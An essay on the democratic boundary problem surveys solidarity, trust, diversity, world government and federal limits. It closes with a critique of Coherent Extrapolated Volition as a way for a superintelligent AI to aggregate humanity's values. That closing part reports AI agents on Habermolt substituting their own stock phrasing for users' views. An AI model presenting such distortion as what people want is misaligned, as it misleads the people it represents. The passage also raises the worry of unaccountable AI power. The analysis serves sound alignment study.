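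Even if individuals need others to recognise them and talk to them, Abizadeh argues, it doesn't follow that groups do. A wall doesn't weigh two kilograms just because each of its bricks does. Members of a group can recognise and talk to one another, so they don't need outsiders for this. He makes a similar point about sovereignty. A state's supreme authority over the people inside it is different from its independence of other states, so a single authority governing everyone could be supreme even if there were no other states.

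One reply is to build a contrast into the definition of solidarity. Blum, in *Three Kinds of Race-Related Solidarity*, describes it as including more concern for fellow members than for human beings as such. Miller (2017), in *Solidarity and its Sources*, lists distinguishing features that bind the members together as its first component. These definitions seem to rule out solidarity with everybody. But someone might care more about people because they share institutions with her than she would if they were merely human, and she could feel this about everyone alive if everyone belonged to the same institutions. Song's own definition is even easier to reconcile with worldwide solidarity, since it requires only that people give each other's interests some weight.

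A better reply is that global solidarity may be psychologically difficult because having an enemy brings people together. Abizadeh shows that such solidarity is conceptually possible, but he accepts that it may face many obstacles. Michal Bauer and colleagues, in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), combined data from studies of several wars and found that people who had suffered more violence tended to join more community groups and cooperate more afterwards. Much of this extra cooperation seemed to be with members of their own group. But war is only one source of cooperation, and Denmark has high trust even though it hasn't fought its neighbours for generations.

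In *Globalization and Human Cooperation* (2009), Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested whether people would cooperate across borders. People in six countries, including Iran, Russia and the United States, could keep tokens, put them into a local pot or put them into a world pot shared with people in other countries. Those whose lives were more connected to the rest of the world gave more to the world pot. This fits the idea that interaction widens concern, though people who already cared about foreigners may have sought out more connections.

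### Whether fair institutions create trust

The best evidence that laws can create trust between strangers comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different rules. Alessandra Cassar, Giovanna d'Adda and Pauline Grosjean ran one with 346 people in Italy and Kosovo, reported in *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* (2014). Participants played a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, who can choose whether to return any of it. They then traded in a market whose rules protected some of them better against cheating, and played the trust game again. Those who had traded under the better rules became more trusting and more trustworthy, even though those rules didn't apply to the second trust game. The experiment shows that institutions can affect trust quickly, but not that the effect lasts beyond the session.

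In *Trusting the State, Trusting Each Other?* (2016), Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen used two Danish surveys that followed the same people for years. They found strong evidence that trust in institutions increases trust in other people, and little evidence of the reverse. Comparing each person's answers over time rules out fixed differences in temperament or upbringing as explanations, but a change in someone's life, such as a divorce or a new job, could still have affected both kinds of trust. The study measured how much people trusted Danish institutions, which may differ from how fair those institutions were.

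Sascha Becker and colleagues found much longer-lasting effects in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!* (2016). They compared people living on either side of the old border of the Habsburg Empire, which had a well-respected local administration and collapsed in 1918. The old border now runs through several countries, so people on both sides within each country have shared a national government for about a century. Those on the Habsburg side trust the courts and police more and report less bribery. This supports Song's view that trust takes time to build and is worth preserving. But this is trust in officials rather than strangers, and the institution that created it was an empire with about a dozen major languages.

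Strong institutions can also undermine trust. *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), by Sara Lowes and colleagues, compares descendants of the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, with descendants of closely related peoples across a river. The kingdom had courts, a police force and taxes from the seventeenth century, while its neighbours did not. In games where players could secretly take more money than the rules allowed, the kingdom's descendants cheated more. Perhaps people make less effort to teach their children honesty when the state will punish theft, or perhaps the kingdom's rulers set a poor example. Either explanation would count against the idea that any working state builds trust. There is better evidence that fair institutions build trust than that powerful ones do, which matches the findings about democratic survival and honest administration.

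### Diversity, identity and redistribution

If solidarity needs a shared identity, ethnic diversity should weaken it. In *Solidarity in diverse societies*, the political philosopher Kymlicka (2015) calls this worry a "progressive's dilemma", in which people on the left seem to have to choose between openness to immigrants and support for the welfare state.

Diversity seems to lower trust, but only slightly. In *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (2020), Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Sønderskov reviewed 87 studies and combined about 1,000 estimates. The average correlation, after the studies' own adjustments, was about −0.03, which accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in trust between people. The correlation was stronger for trust in neighbours and when researchers measured diversity in smaller areas. In an earlier Danish study, Dinesen and Sønderskov found that diversity within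 80 metres of a person's home reduced trust, but they found no such effect over larger areas.

This finding is a problem for anyone who uses diversity to argue against a larger demos. A union of Denmark and Portugal would be more diverse than either country, but it wouldn't change who lived within 80 metres of anybody. The finding doesn't settle the matter, because a common government could make people depend on foreigners they never meet, and most of these studies don't measure that.

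Effects on redistribution may be larger. Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed more than 20,000 people in six rich countries for *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023). They asked a randomly chosen half about immigration before redistribution, and this half supported redistribution less than the others did. Because the groups were random, the difference can't be explained by one being richer or more conservative. But a reminder about immigration in a survey may not change how people vote. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many immigrants there were.

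Evidence from actual immigration is more disputed. Between 1985 and 1994, Sweden placed refugees in municipalities across the country. Matz Dahlberg, Karin Edmark and Heléne Lundqvist found in 2012 that residents became less supportive of social benefits where more refugees arrived. Lena Nekby and Per Pettersson-Lidbom later criticised the study's sample and its measures of opinion and refugee placement. When they reanalysed the data to correct these problems, they found no relationship.

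National identity doesn't reliably increase support for redistribution either. In *A Model of Social Identity* (2009), Moses Shayo found that in most rich democracies, people who identified more strongly with their nation supported redistribution less. Miller could answer that his claim is about what a whole society shares, not which of its members are most patriotic. An experiment by John Transue (2007) fits his view better. White residents of the Minneapolis area were more willing to pay taxes for minority students' education when first asked how close they felt to other Americans than when first asked about their own ethnic group. A sense of common nationality can therefore increase support for redistribution, at least when it includes the people who would benefit. Transue's participants could already identify as Americans, so the experiment doesn't show whether another shared identity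 would have worked as well.

### Cities, states and continents

States seem to affect how much people trust each other. In recent rounds of the World Values Survey, about three in four people in Denmark said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than one in ten in Brazil. But countries also differ in wealth, inequality and much else, so these figures can't show how much of the gap is due to their institutions.

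In *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), Edward Miguel tried to isolate the effect of government policy by comparing a rural district in western Kenya with a similar one in Tanzania. After independence, Tanzania promoted Swahili as a common language and taught a national identity in schools, while Kenyan politics remained more ethnic. Ethnically diverse communities in the Kenyan district raised much less money for their primary schools than homogeneous ones, but in the Tanzanian district they didn't. This is some of the best evidence for giving the state a special role, because it suggests that a state can build solidarity across ethnic lines within a generation. But the study covers only two districts, and other differences between them might explain the result. It also compares two states, so it can't show that an East African federation would have done worse with the same policies.

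A city's residents may care a good deal about one another, but the city can't redistribute much if its richest residents can avoid its taxes by moving ten kilometres away. Leaving a country is harder, so a state has more room to act on its citizens' solidarity. The same reasoning can favour something larger than a state, because companies can move money abroad more easily than people can move house. Habermas argues that competition for capital pushes governments to cut taxes and accept more inequality, and that a stronger political union could recover some of the power they have lost.

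European governments took a step in this direction in 2020, during the pandemic, when they agreed to a €750 billion recovery fund financed by joint borrowing. The fund included €390 billion in grants, with the largest shares going to Italy and Spain. It was a bargain that every government had to accept. During four days of negotiation, the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden got the grants reduced from €500 billion and secured larger rebates on their contributions to the EU budget.

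## Whether a world state would meet the same conditions

Four governments could shrink Europe's recovery fund because it needed every member's agreement. A world state, meaning a single authority with enforcement power over all of humanity, could settle such a dispute by a vote. Its demos would also include everyone, including the Danes near Barsebäck, the Mexican farmer and the stateless woman whom no country will admit, and they would all remain members from one decision to the next.

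A world state is the hardest test for the state-bounded view because it would have both a stable public and an enforcer. Shifting electorates lack a stable public and may lack an enforcer. Song acknowledges that a world state is appealing because it could protect rights as a territorial state does and also give a voice to people whom foreign governments now harm.

The need for an enforcer counts in favour of a world state. Governments disagree about borders and debts much as Kant's buyer and owner disagree about the horse, and no court can make a powerful government accept its verdict. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant concluded that reason requires states to submit to common laws, in a union that would grow to include every people on earth. He settled for a voluntary league because states did not want such a union and, he thought, nobody could rightfully force them into it when they already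 had laws of their own. *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state* (Dufek 2013) disagrees with cosmopolitans who hope to achieve worldwide justice through dispersed institutions, without a central authority that can compel anyone.

### A looser kind of world state

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt describes a world state much looser than one with a single president, army and set of laws. Like Song, he follows Weber in requiring a state to have a monopoly on legitimate violence. For the world to meet this standard, countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force.

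Culture, the economy and most politics could stay local in a world state. Countries could keep their armies and lend them to joint operations, as NATO members do. Wendt doesn't think a world state would need a single leader with final authority, as long as public deliberation led to decisions that bound everyone. He says a completed European Union extended to the whole globe would be a world state.

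The national armies are a weak point, because if a member with nuclear weapons ignored a binding decision, the others could enforce it only by risking the kind of war they had formed a world state to prevent. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in 1861, when eleven states left and raised an army. More than 600,000 soldiers died before the federal government won. A central government with more force of its own could deal with disobedience more easily, but it would also be more dangerous.

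Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable. He cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 countries now. Song doubts that the great powers will give up control of their own security. But even if Wendt is right, a world state would not necessarily be democratic.

### Despotism and collapse

Kant feared a universal monarchy, in which one power had overcome all the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so this monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that he feared such a government would be both all-powerful and powerless. John Rawls followed Kant in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), writing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions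 kept fighting for their freedom.

These fears are compatible, since a government may be unable to collect taxes in a remote region and still able to bomb it. The fear of collapse relies on the premise that rights need enforcement, because a government that can't enforce its laws in a province can't protect anyone there. Song's premise about rights also assumes that something restrains the enforcer, and the fear of despotism depends on that assumption.

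Distance was a better reason to expect a world state to collapse in 1795 than it is now, because an order from London then took about six months to reach Calcutta. Many governments still can't control their own territory, but often not because of its size. Somalia, for example, had fewer than ten million people when its government collapsed in 1991.

Kant and Rawls were describing different kinds of world state from Wendt's. Kant was criticising a monarchy, and his own ideal was a world republic of free and equal individuals. Rawls meant a unified regime with the powers that central governments normally have. Wendt argues that a despotic world state would be unstable, because people whom it did not recognise as equals would keep struggling against it. That is little comfort, because an unstable regime can still oppress people for the rest of their lives. He also thinks a world state that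 did recognise everyone as equals would be unlikely to become despotic, but this is close to true by definition.

### No rival and no exit

The fear of a permanent despotism is not really about size. Suppose a disaster leaves only half a million people alive, all on one island under one government. This world state has roughly the population of Malta, so its citizens can easily meet their representatives. But if the government turns on them, they have nowhere to flee and no foreign country to help them. India has about 1.4 billion people, but it has neighbours and rivals, and its people can leave, so the fear applies less to India than to the island.

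In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) stresses that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad. About three million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built a wall to keep the rest in. *The Right to Emigrate* defends the right to leave partly as a protection against social inequality. But people can use that right only if another country lets them in. In 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, in France, to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and hardly any offered to accept more. *The Right to Emigrate* therefore argues that states have a collective duty to set up a migration system that makes leaving possible in practice.

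A federal world state could make some escapes easier. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South for other parts of the United States without needing visas. People could leave an oppressive province of a world state in the same way, but they would have no escape if the central authority oppressed them.

Other countries can also shelter exiles, print banned books and sometimes remove a tyrant by force, as Tanzania's army did to Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. A world state would have no other countries to do this, so a despotism might last longer. Suppose each of many separate states has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming a despotism, and each despotism has a 4 percent chance per year of ending. The share of states that are despotisms will settle at the first rate divided by the sum of the two, which is one fifth. Now suppose a world state is only a quarter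 as likely to become a despotism, at 0.25 percent a year, but its despotism also has only a 0.25 percent chance per year of ending. In the long run, it will be a despotism half the time, and everyone in the world will live under despotism during those periods.

These figures are invented, and people inside a country often end a dictatorship themselves, as Portuguese army officers did in 1974. But the example shows why a low risk of despotism isn't enough. To do as well as the separate states, the world state would need to be four times as likely to escape despotism in any year as to fall into it. The same applies to anything else with worldwide power, including an AI system.

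For some people, the present system offers little more protection than this. Wendt asks to whom the United States was accountable for killing thousands of civilians in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and whether unaccountable violence against outsiders isn't itself despotism. An Afghan villager could not vote against an American president and had little hope of moving out of range of American aircraft. The political theorist James Bohman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares bounded democracies to "a thousand tiny fortresses" in which citizens dominate noncitizens.

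Song replies that an undemocratic world state would not fix this and might make it worse, because a dominant country could act through the state's institutions and describe its violence as police action. Her fear has some support in the United Nations, where five countries can each veto any Security Council enforcement action, including action against themselves. Those countries would probably demand similar privileges in a world constitution. Her objection is strong against the world state that governments would be likely to negotiate now, but it doesn't apply to one in which powerful countries had to obey the same law as everyone else.

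### Whether federal limits would hold

The usual answer to the fear of despotism is to divide power. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes that world institutions have the final say on some matters and states on others, so that nobody has ultimate authority over everything. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that someone must still decide which level a question belongs to and be able to enforce the decision. If the world institutions decide, they judge the extent of their own powers, and if nobody does, disputes between the levels return everyone to a state of nature. *Doing things by halves* (Ulaş, 2016) also criticises proposals that fall between separate states and a federal world state.

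Somin doubts that federal limits on central power last, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained much power over time. American federal spending has grown from about 2 percent of national output before the First World War to more than 20 percent. But a stronger centre can sometimes advance political equality. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal government sent officials to register Black voters whom Southern states had turned away. Southern politicians had defended excluding these voters by appealing to states' rights.

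Events in Kashmir support Somin better. India's constitution allows the national parliament to redraw a state's borders without the state's consent. In 2019 the government ended the special autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, detained many of its politicians and turned the state into two territories under closer central control. A world government with similar powers could do this to a whole country. A constitution can be stricter. The American one, for example, forbids Congress to divide a state without its legislature's consent. But a written rule helps only if the central government obeys the courts, and in a world state no outside power could press it to obey.

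### Cultural variety

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that some cultures and most orthodox religions need more separation than a global state would allow. His objection rests on the value of distinct ways of life and the belief that state borders protect them, not on any of Song's premises about enforcement, trust or accountability. Song could connect it to political equality, because she counts religious freedom as part of democracy. But a world state that met her conditions would have to protect that freedom, so the objection would apply only to a world state that didn't meet them.

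Existing states haven't reliably protected cultural variety either, as the treatment of Breton speakers in France and the Saanich in Canada shows. India has done better in some respects, which suggests that a single government can leave room for a lot of variety. It redrew most of its internal borders along linguistic lines in 1956, its constitution lists 22 languages, and Hindus, Muslims and Christians largely follow different family laws.

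Walzer also argues that because human values are so diverse, people pursue them best through many independent agents. If a world government adopted a bad banking law everywhere, nobody could compare the results with those of a country that had chosen differently. That is a good reason to leave banking law to individual countries, as Wendt's version of a world state would if its federal limits held.

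### How much each voter would count

Dahl objects that a larger demos dilutes each member's voice. The objection appeals to political equality in some sense other than equality between votes, since votes stay equal in a larger electorate. In the earlier example of Eva, the chance of an even split shrinks with the square root of the number of other voters. With as many voters as India's 2024 general election, about 640 million, the chance that one vote decides between two options is about 1 in 32,000. With four billion voters, it is about 1 in 79,000, which is 60 percent lower, but the chance was already negligible.

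The number of people each representative serves is a more practical measure. Malta has one member of parliament for about every 7,000 residents. In the directly elected house of India's parliament, the figure is about 2.7 million. A world parliament with 1,000 members would have one for every 8.2 million people. That is only about three times India's figure, which is itself nearly 400 times Malta's. Someone who thinks India is small enough to be a democracy can't easily reject a world parliament on this ground alone.

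Song also expects a worldwide demos to worsen inequalities of information and motivation, as shifting electorates would. Laura Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* (2014), answers that parties and professional politicians already reduce how much voters need to know about national politics. She sees no reason why global parties could not do the same, and notes that members of the European Parliament tend to vote with their party rather than their country. But a party that campaigned in every country would need a lot of money, so it might help voters understand the issues while giving its donors more influence.

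A world government would know in advance which public it had to answer to, because that public would be everyone. But it would struggle to give that public the explanations Theuns requires, across thousands of languages. India shows that a very large public can still punish its rulers. Its voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977, after she had jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties, and in 2024 they deprived Narendra Modi's party of its majority. India is contested evidence, however, because V-Dem reclassified it in 2021 as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds elections without meeting the other standards of democracy. The Indian government rejects that label.

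Wendt also cites large democracies, but he adds that democracy is not the only basis of legitimacy, and that equal recognition, prosperity and efficiency may matter as much, perhaps more in a world state. Song finds this revealing, and she has a point. If a world state were legitimate mainly because it kept the peace and made people richer, people would have a reason to want one, but this would not show that the state met the conditions of democracy.

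### What the evidence on size shows

Song's evidence that turnout is higher in very small countries comes partly from the political scientist André Blais. Voters there may be more likely to think they can change the result, or parties may find it easier to mobilise voters when there are fewer per seat. But Blais found that turnout differed mainly between very small countries and all the rest. If so, a country of fifty million has already lost the advantage of being small, and there is little reason to expect turnout to fall much further in a world state. About two-thirds of registered voters took part in India's 2024 election, compared with fewer than half of voters in the much smaller Switzerland in 2023.

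Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*, tests the idea that a global democracy could not meet the necessary conditions for democracy. On size, he relies partly on a 2006 study by the economist Andrew Rose, *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, which used data on about 200 countries over 40 years. Larger countries scored significantly higher on the Polity IV index and on Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. They scored lower on the World Bank's measure of voice and accountability, but not statistically significantly so. Koenig-Archibugi infers that global democracy may be unlikely but is not impossible.

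Song objects that these measures set too low a standard. Besides giving Switzerland its top score before women could vote there, Polity described the United States as fully inclusive from 1871. Her objection shows that a high Polity score doesn't prove political equality, but it does less to undermine Rose's comparison, because most countries had universal suffrage for most of the years he studied. A more serious problem is that Polity leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, the ones where Blais found that size mattered.

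Later research is mixed. Denmark merged most of its municipalities in 2007, cutting their number from 271 to 98. In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011), David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew used this reform to compare people whose municipality had grown with people whose municipality had stayed the same size. They found that living in a larger municipality made people less confident that they could understand and take part in local politics. This is better evidence for Song than comparisons between countries are, because all the municipalities had the same national laws and culture.

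In *A General Theory of Power Concentration* (2018), John Gerring, Matthew Maguire and Jillian Jaeger found that countries with more people tend to divide power among more institutions, and that American states, counties and municipalities follow a similar pattern. This counts against the idea that a larger population leads naturally to despotism.

These studies provide little evidence about a demos of eight billion. Only India and China have more than 350 million people, and each has less than a fifth of the world's population. The studies also provide no evidence about what happens without rivals or exit, because every country in them had both.

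### Whether humanity could be a demos

Many sceptics hold that there can be no global democracy because there is no global demos. Valentini points out that the lack of a global demos could mean either that no decisions apply to everyone or that humanity is not yet a group capable of running a democracy together. She rejects the first claim. Border controls and international property rules coerce almost everybody, and climate policy affects everybody, so she thinks both principles of inclusion support some global decision-making. This step looks weaker given her later work, *Who Should Decide?*, where she doubts that any single principle of inclusion holds generally.

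She accepts the second claim. She imagines a democratic climate organisation that orders the United States to admit millions of people from Bangladesh and the Maldives because the sea is about to submerge their homes. Such a body would almost certainly not reach this decision today, and the United States would most likely refuse to comply.

But Valentini thinks humanity could someday become a demos. She argues that large democracies manage with some trust and a few shared principles, without strong solidarity among all their citizens. An unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a rich Spanish banker. That much trust and agreement may be enough for Wendt's world state, which would control the use of force and could leave taxes and pensions to its members. But a world state that did not redistribute would lack political equality in Song's sense, because a Swiss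 banker and a farmer in Malawi would each have one vote but the banker would have far more opportunity to influence the result.

Another worry is that people become a demos only by uniting against a ruler, so a global despotism would have to come before a global democracy. Valentini replies that fear of nuclear war might unite them instead, or that existing bodies for trade, finance and the environment could gradually become democratic. Her standard is whether there is reason to hope people can achieve an ideal without causing unacceptable moral harm. Opponents of slavery did not have to prove that a society could do without it before working for abolition.

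This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to keep an ideal, but it doesn't determine where to draw the boundaries of a demos now. Song and Valentini can both be right. A worldwide demos may become possible, but trying to create one today might still leave people with less political equality than they have. Valentini herself warns that trying to establish global democracy before its preconditions exist could be dangerous.

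### Reform without the boundary problem

In *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, Nili argues that the boundary problem is a distraction from global reform. We can know that a racist franchise is wrong without a theory of the demos, and exclusion isn't wrong in itself, since universities routinely turn away job candidates. The needs of poor and oppressed people are a strong reason to let them settle in safer countries, and would be just as strong a reason if nobody had raised the boundary problem.

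Nili also argues that Abizadeh's view that foreigners are entitled to a say over border controls has an awkward consequence. Democratic laws have a special claim to obedience because their makers treat people as equals. If a state denies equality to billions of foreigners by controlling its borders without them, its whole legal system seems to lose that claim, as it would under official racial segregation. Its citizens would then have no general duty to obey its laws, even those unrelated to borders. Abizadeh could reply that a state may wrong outsiders and still treat its citizens as equals, but he would then have to explain why a state that segregates its residents by race couldn't give the same reply.

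If Nili is right, the case for a world state should rest on its ability to prevent wars or protect the climate, and the case against it on the risk of tyranny. Including everyone would settle who belongs to the largest demos, but a federal world state would still need internal borders. The political scientist Hans Agné proposes that all of humanity take part in decisions about territorial boundaries. Under his proposal, Northern Ireland's 1.9 million people would be less than one four-thousandth of those deciding which country they belonged to.

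## Which premises still hold when an AI acts on idealized values

Agné would have all of humanity take part in deciding where borders run. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed taking account of all of humanity without asking anyone to take part. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where they agreed. Because nobody would have to vote, Song's premises about getting people to participate may not apply to such an AI, though her premises about treating them as equals still might.

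### From a glass of juice to a population

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, illustrates extrapolated volition with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There is only lemonade, so you bring that, because you expect your friend would have asked for it after seeing inside the fridge. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by imagining what they would want if they were better informed, and acting on that. If there were orange juice but it was poisonous, you wouldn't help your friend by bringing it, even though they asked for it.

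People can also change their minds for reasons other than new facts. Someone bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about where feuds lead. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes for the public good might change their mind after realizing how much of the wish came from bitterness towards people who wear them. A person's **extrapolated volition** is what they would want if they were better informed, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

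**Coherent extrapolated volition**, or CEV, extends this idea to a population:

1. The builders choose the **extrapolation base**, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky chooses everyone alive.
2. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as the later steps require.
3. It idealizes the models by predicting what people would want with more knowledge, more time to think and more of the character they wish they had. It also predicts how they would influence one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.
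4. It looks for agreement, which is not the same as a majority. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent.
5. It acts where people agree and leaves the rest alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from an AI that turned people into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and stay out of the pizza.

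Yudkowsky thought of CEV as a starting point. Its first result might be a different procedure, which would then replace it. Arbital adds that CEV is much too difficult for anyone to attempt with the first advanced AI they build.

The choice of whose values an AI idealizes can determine the result even though nobody votes. Suppose 10 million people live upstream on a river and 30 million live downstream in another country. After reflection, those upstream would want a dam and those downstream would oppose it. An AI that idealized only the upstream country's values would find agreement and build the dam. An AI that included both countries would find no agreement on building it. If the dam already existed, that AI would find no agreement on removing it either, so the outcome would depend on who had acted first.

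### Why everyone alive

Yudkowsky's case for including everyone begins with fairness. He says the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He also dislikes the idea of giving extra weight to wise or kind people, because programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy.

Yudkowsky also wants a rule for whose values to include that rivals can accept before they know the result. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree to extrapolate everyone's values. Arbital calls including everyone an obvious Schelling point, meaning an option that people settle on together because it stands out. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and asks what advice they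 would give an atheist American in the same position. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and he could give them the same advice.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects this way of thinking about AI. It takes the story to mean that the two sides discover they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on a procedure, which the terrorists hope will lead everyone to Islam. Agreement on a procedure is easier to reach but more fragile, because at least one side may be badly disappointed by the result.

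The third reason is that a base of living humans leaves room for wider concern later. If people would care more about animals after reflection, the AI would protect animals. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolated majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees. If the builders included all mammals in the base from the start, and this was a mistake, it might be impossible to undo. Arbital says much the same about the dead, whom the idealized living could choose to include.

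This reasoning could also justify a base of only the builders, who could trust their own idealized selves to include everyone else. Arbital recognises the problem and replies that other living people can object or withdraw their support, which animals and the dead cannot. Yet it includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't object either. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems unfair and that they will live in the future the AI creates. Chimpanzees are also powerless and alive, and they will live in that future too. So the line around humanity seems to rest on a prior judgement that humans come first.

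The idealized members could also make the base smaller. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of humanity agreed with one another and 20 percent did not, the 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise the rest. The base's existing members decide whether it grows or shrinks, just as existing voters decide whether to admit new ones under Rodin's rule.

### Equal weight and its rivals

A reader commenting on the Arbital page denies that equal weight for each living person is the obvious choice. The reader imagines five people with different proposals. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive. Bob would include every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The reader says that these are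 a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and that none stands out strongly enough to end the argument.

The differences between them are large. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born, so Dennis's proposal would give the living only about 7 percent of the total weight.

According to the comment, equal weight may also fail to prevent conflict, because people who already have a lot of influence, including most AI researchers, investors and regulators, would lose most of it. If the aim is to stop anyone from fighting over the AI, it might be more natural to give each person enough weight that they have no reason to fight. An AI might make everyone so rich that the division hardly mattered to people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and they can't all get their way however rich they are.

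Another simple option for a government that built such an AI would be to count only its own citizens' values. Neither Yudkowsky nor the comment discusses this option, but their arguments are relevant to it. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an American government counted everyone alive instead, its citizens' share of the weight would fall from 100 percent to about 4 percent. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept an AI that counted only one another's citizens, and everyone alive might be the only group they could all accept. That argument fails if one government is so far ahead that it doesn't need the others' agreement.

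Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal influence either, because the rule for combining people's wishes also matters. Suppose people bargain over the future, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this rule would give 1 percent of them enormous bargaining power if they wanted to create a hell for everyone else. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a 1 percent chance of hell outweighs a 99 percent chance of heaven. Everyone else would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in exchange for not causing harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

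### The costs of taking part

Song wrote about institutions that people run, and Yudkowsky wrote about an AI without discussing the boundary problem. Neither has applied her premises to his proposal, so applying them here is an inference.

Much of her case against a very large demos concerns turnout, information and motivation. These problems don't arise when an AI uses a model of each person, because the model doesn't have to turn out to vote and the AI supplies the facts. A woman with two jobs has the same weight as her retired neighbour, even if she has never read about the issue.

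Dilution also matters less, because people's wishes count whether or not they feel motivated to take part. Dahl's objection still applies in that each person has a very small share, though everyone's share is equal. Each share of a base of eight billion is about 15,000 times smaller than a share of a base the size of Malta's population.

A larger population may not make the prediction much harder. Yudkowsky suggests that an approximate extrapolation might give 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of humanity would agree on some proposition. If sampling were the only source of error, the AI could reach this precision with perfect models of about 2,700 randomly chosen people, and it would need about the same number for a large country as for the whole world. However, it would then model only a tiny fraction of people. Yudkowsky says he would like to know that his own choices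 played a part, because it would give him "a sense of meaning and participation", but he guesses that CEV could work without this.

AI systems already predict people's political choices with some success. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn from a list of 67, and language models trained on some of their answers predicted other answers. The models did better than a rule that assumed people on the left or right always preferred their own candidate's policies. Adding predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were far weaker than today's.

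But the researchers could check a prediction about a Brazilian voter against her answer. CEV requires predicting what she would think after, say, fifty years of reflection, which nobody can check because that version of her doesn't exist. A modern voter is also easier to model than a farmer who has never been online, so information could again be unequal, this time because the AI knows some people better than others. Reading everyone's brain completely would solve this but raise other obvious problems.

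*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying kind of error on the public website of the same name, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 means identical texts. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the language models' own habits were replacing the users' views. This would be especially dangerous for CEV, which treats agreement as a reason to act. If the AI made its models of people too similar, it would find agreement that didn't exist among the people themselves.

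Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents had submitted opinions on the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but attention remains scarce even when people only have to check what an AI has said for them. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) considers AI systems that vote for people who abstain. It finds that some voting methods cope well with the systems' errors, but concludes that participation is "irreplaceable" as a safeguard. This argument for participation rests on getting good results, so a sufficiently accurate AI could in principle overcome it.

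### Solidarity inside the values

Song thinks solidarity helps people listen to opponents, accept defeat and pay for programmes that benefit others. An AI could find points of agreement without requiring people to meet. How much it needed the losers to cooperate would depend on how it enforced its decisions. But solidarity would affect the decisions themselves, because much of what people want concerns other people.

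Yudkowsky hopes that love will add up across a population while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposing wishes, whereas people who wish everyone well all want the same thing. But hatreds cancel only if they are balanced. If nine-tenths of a population despises the other tenth, very little cancels. Hatreds also add up when groups that dislike each other share a target, as many European peoples have in their hostility to Roma.

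If this hatred rests on false beliefs or on impulses people wish they didn't have, idealization might remove much of it. Yudkowsky thinks this is likely but admits he could be wrong. If only 20 percent of people cared about fairness, the others might approve a rule allowing anyone with a powerful computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it.

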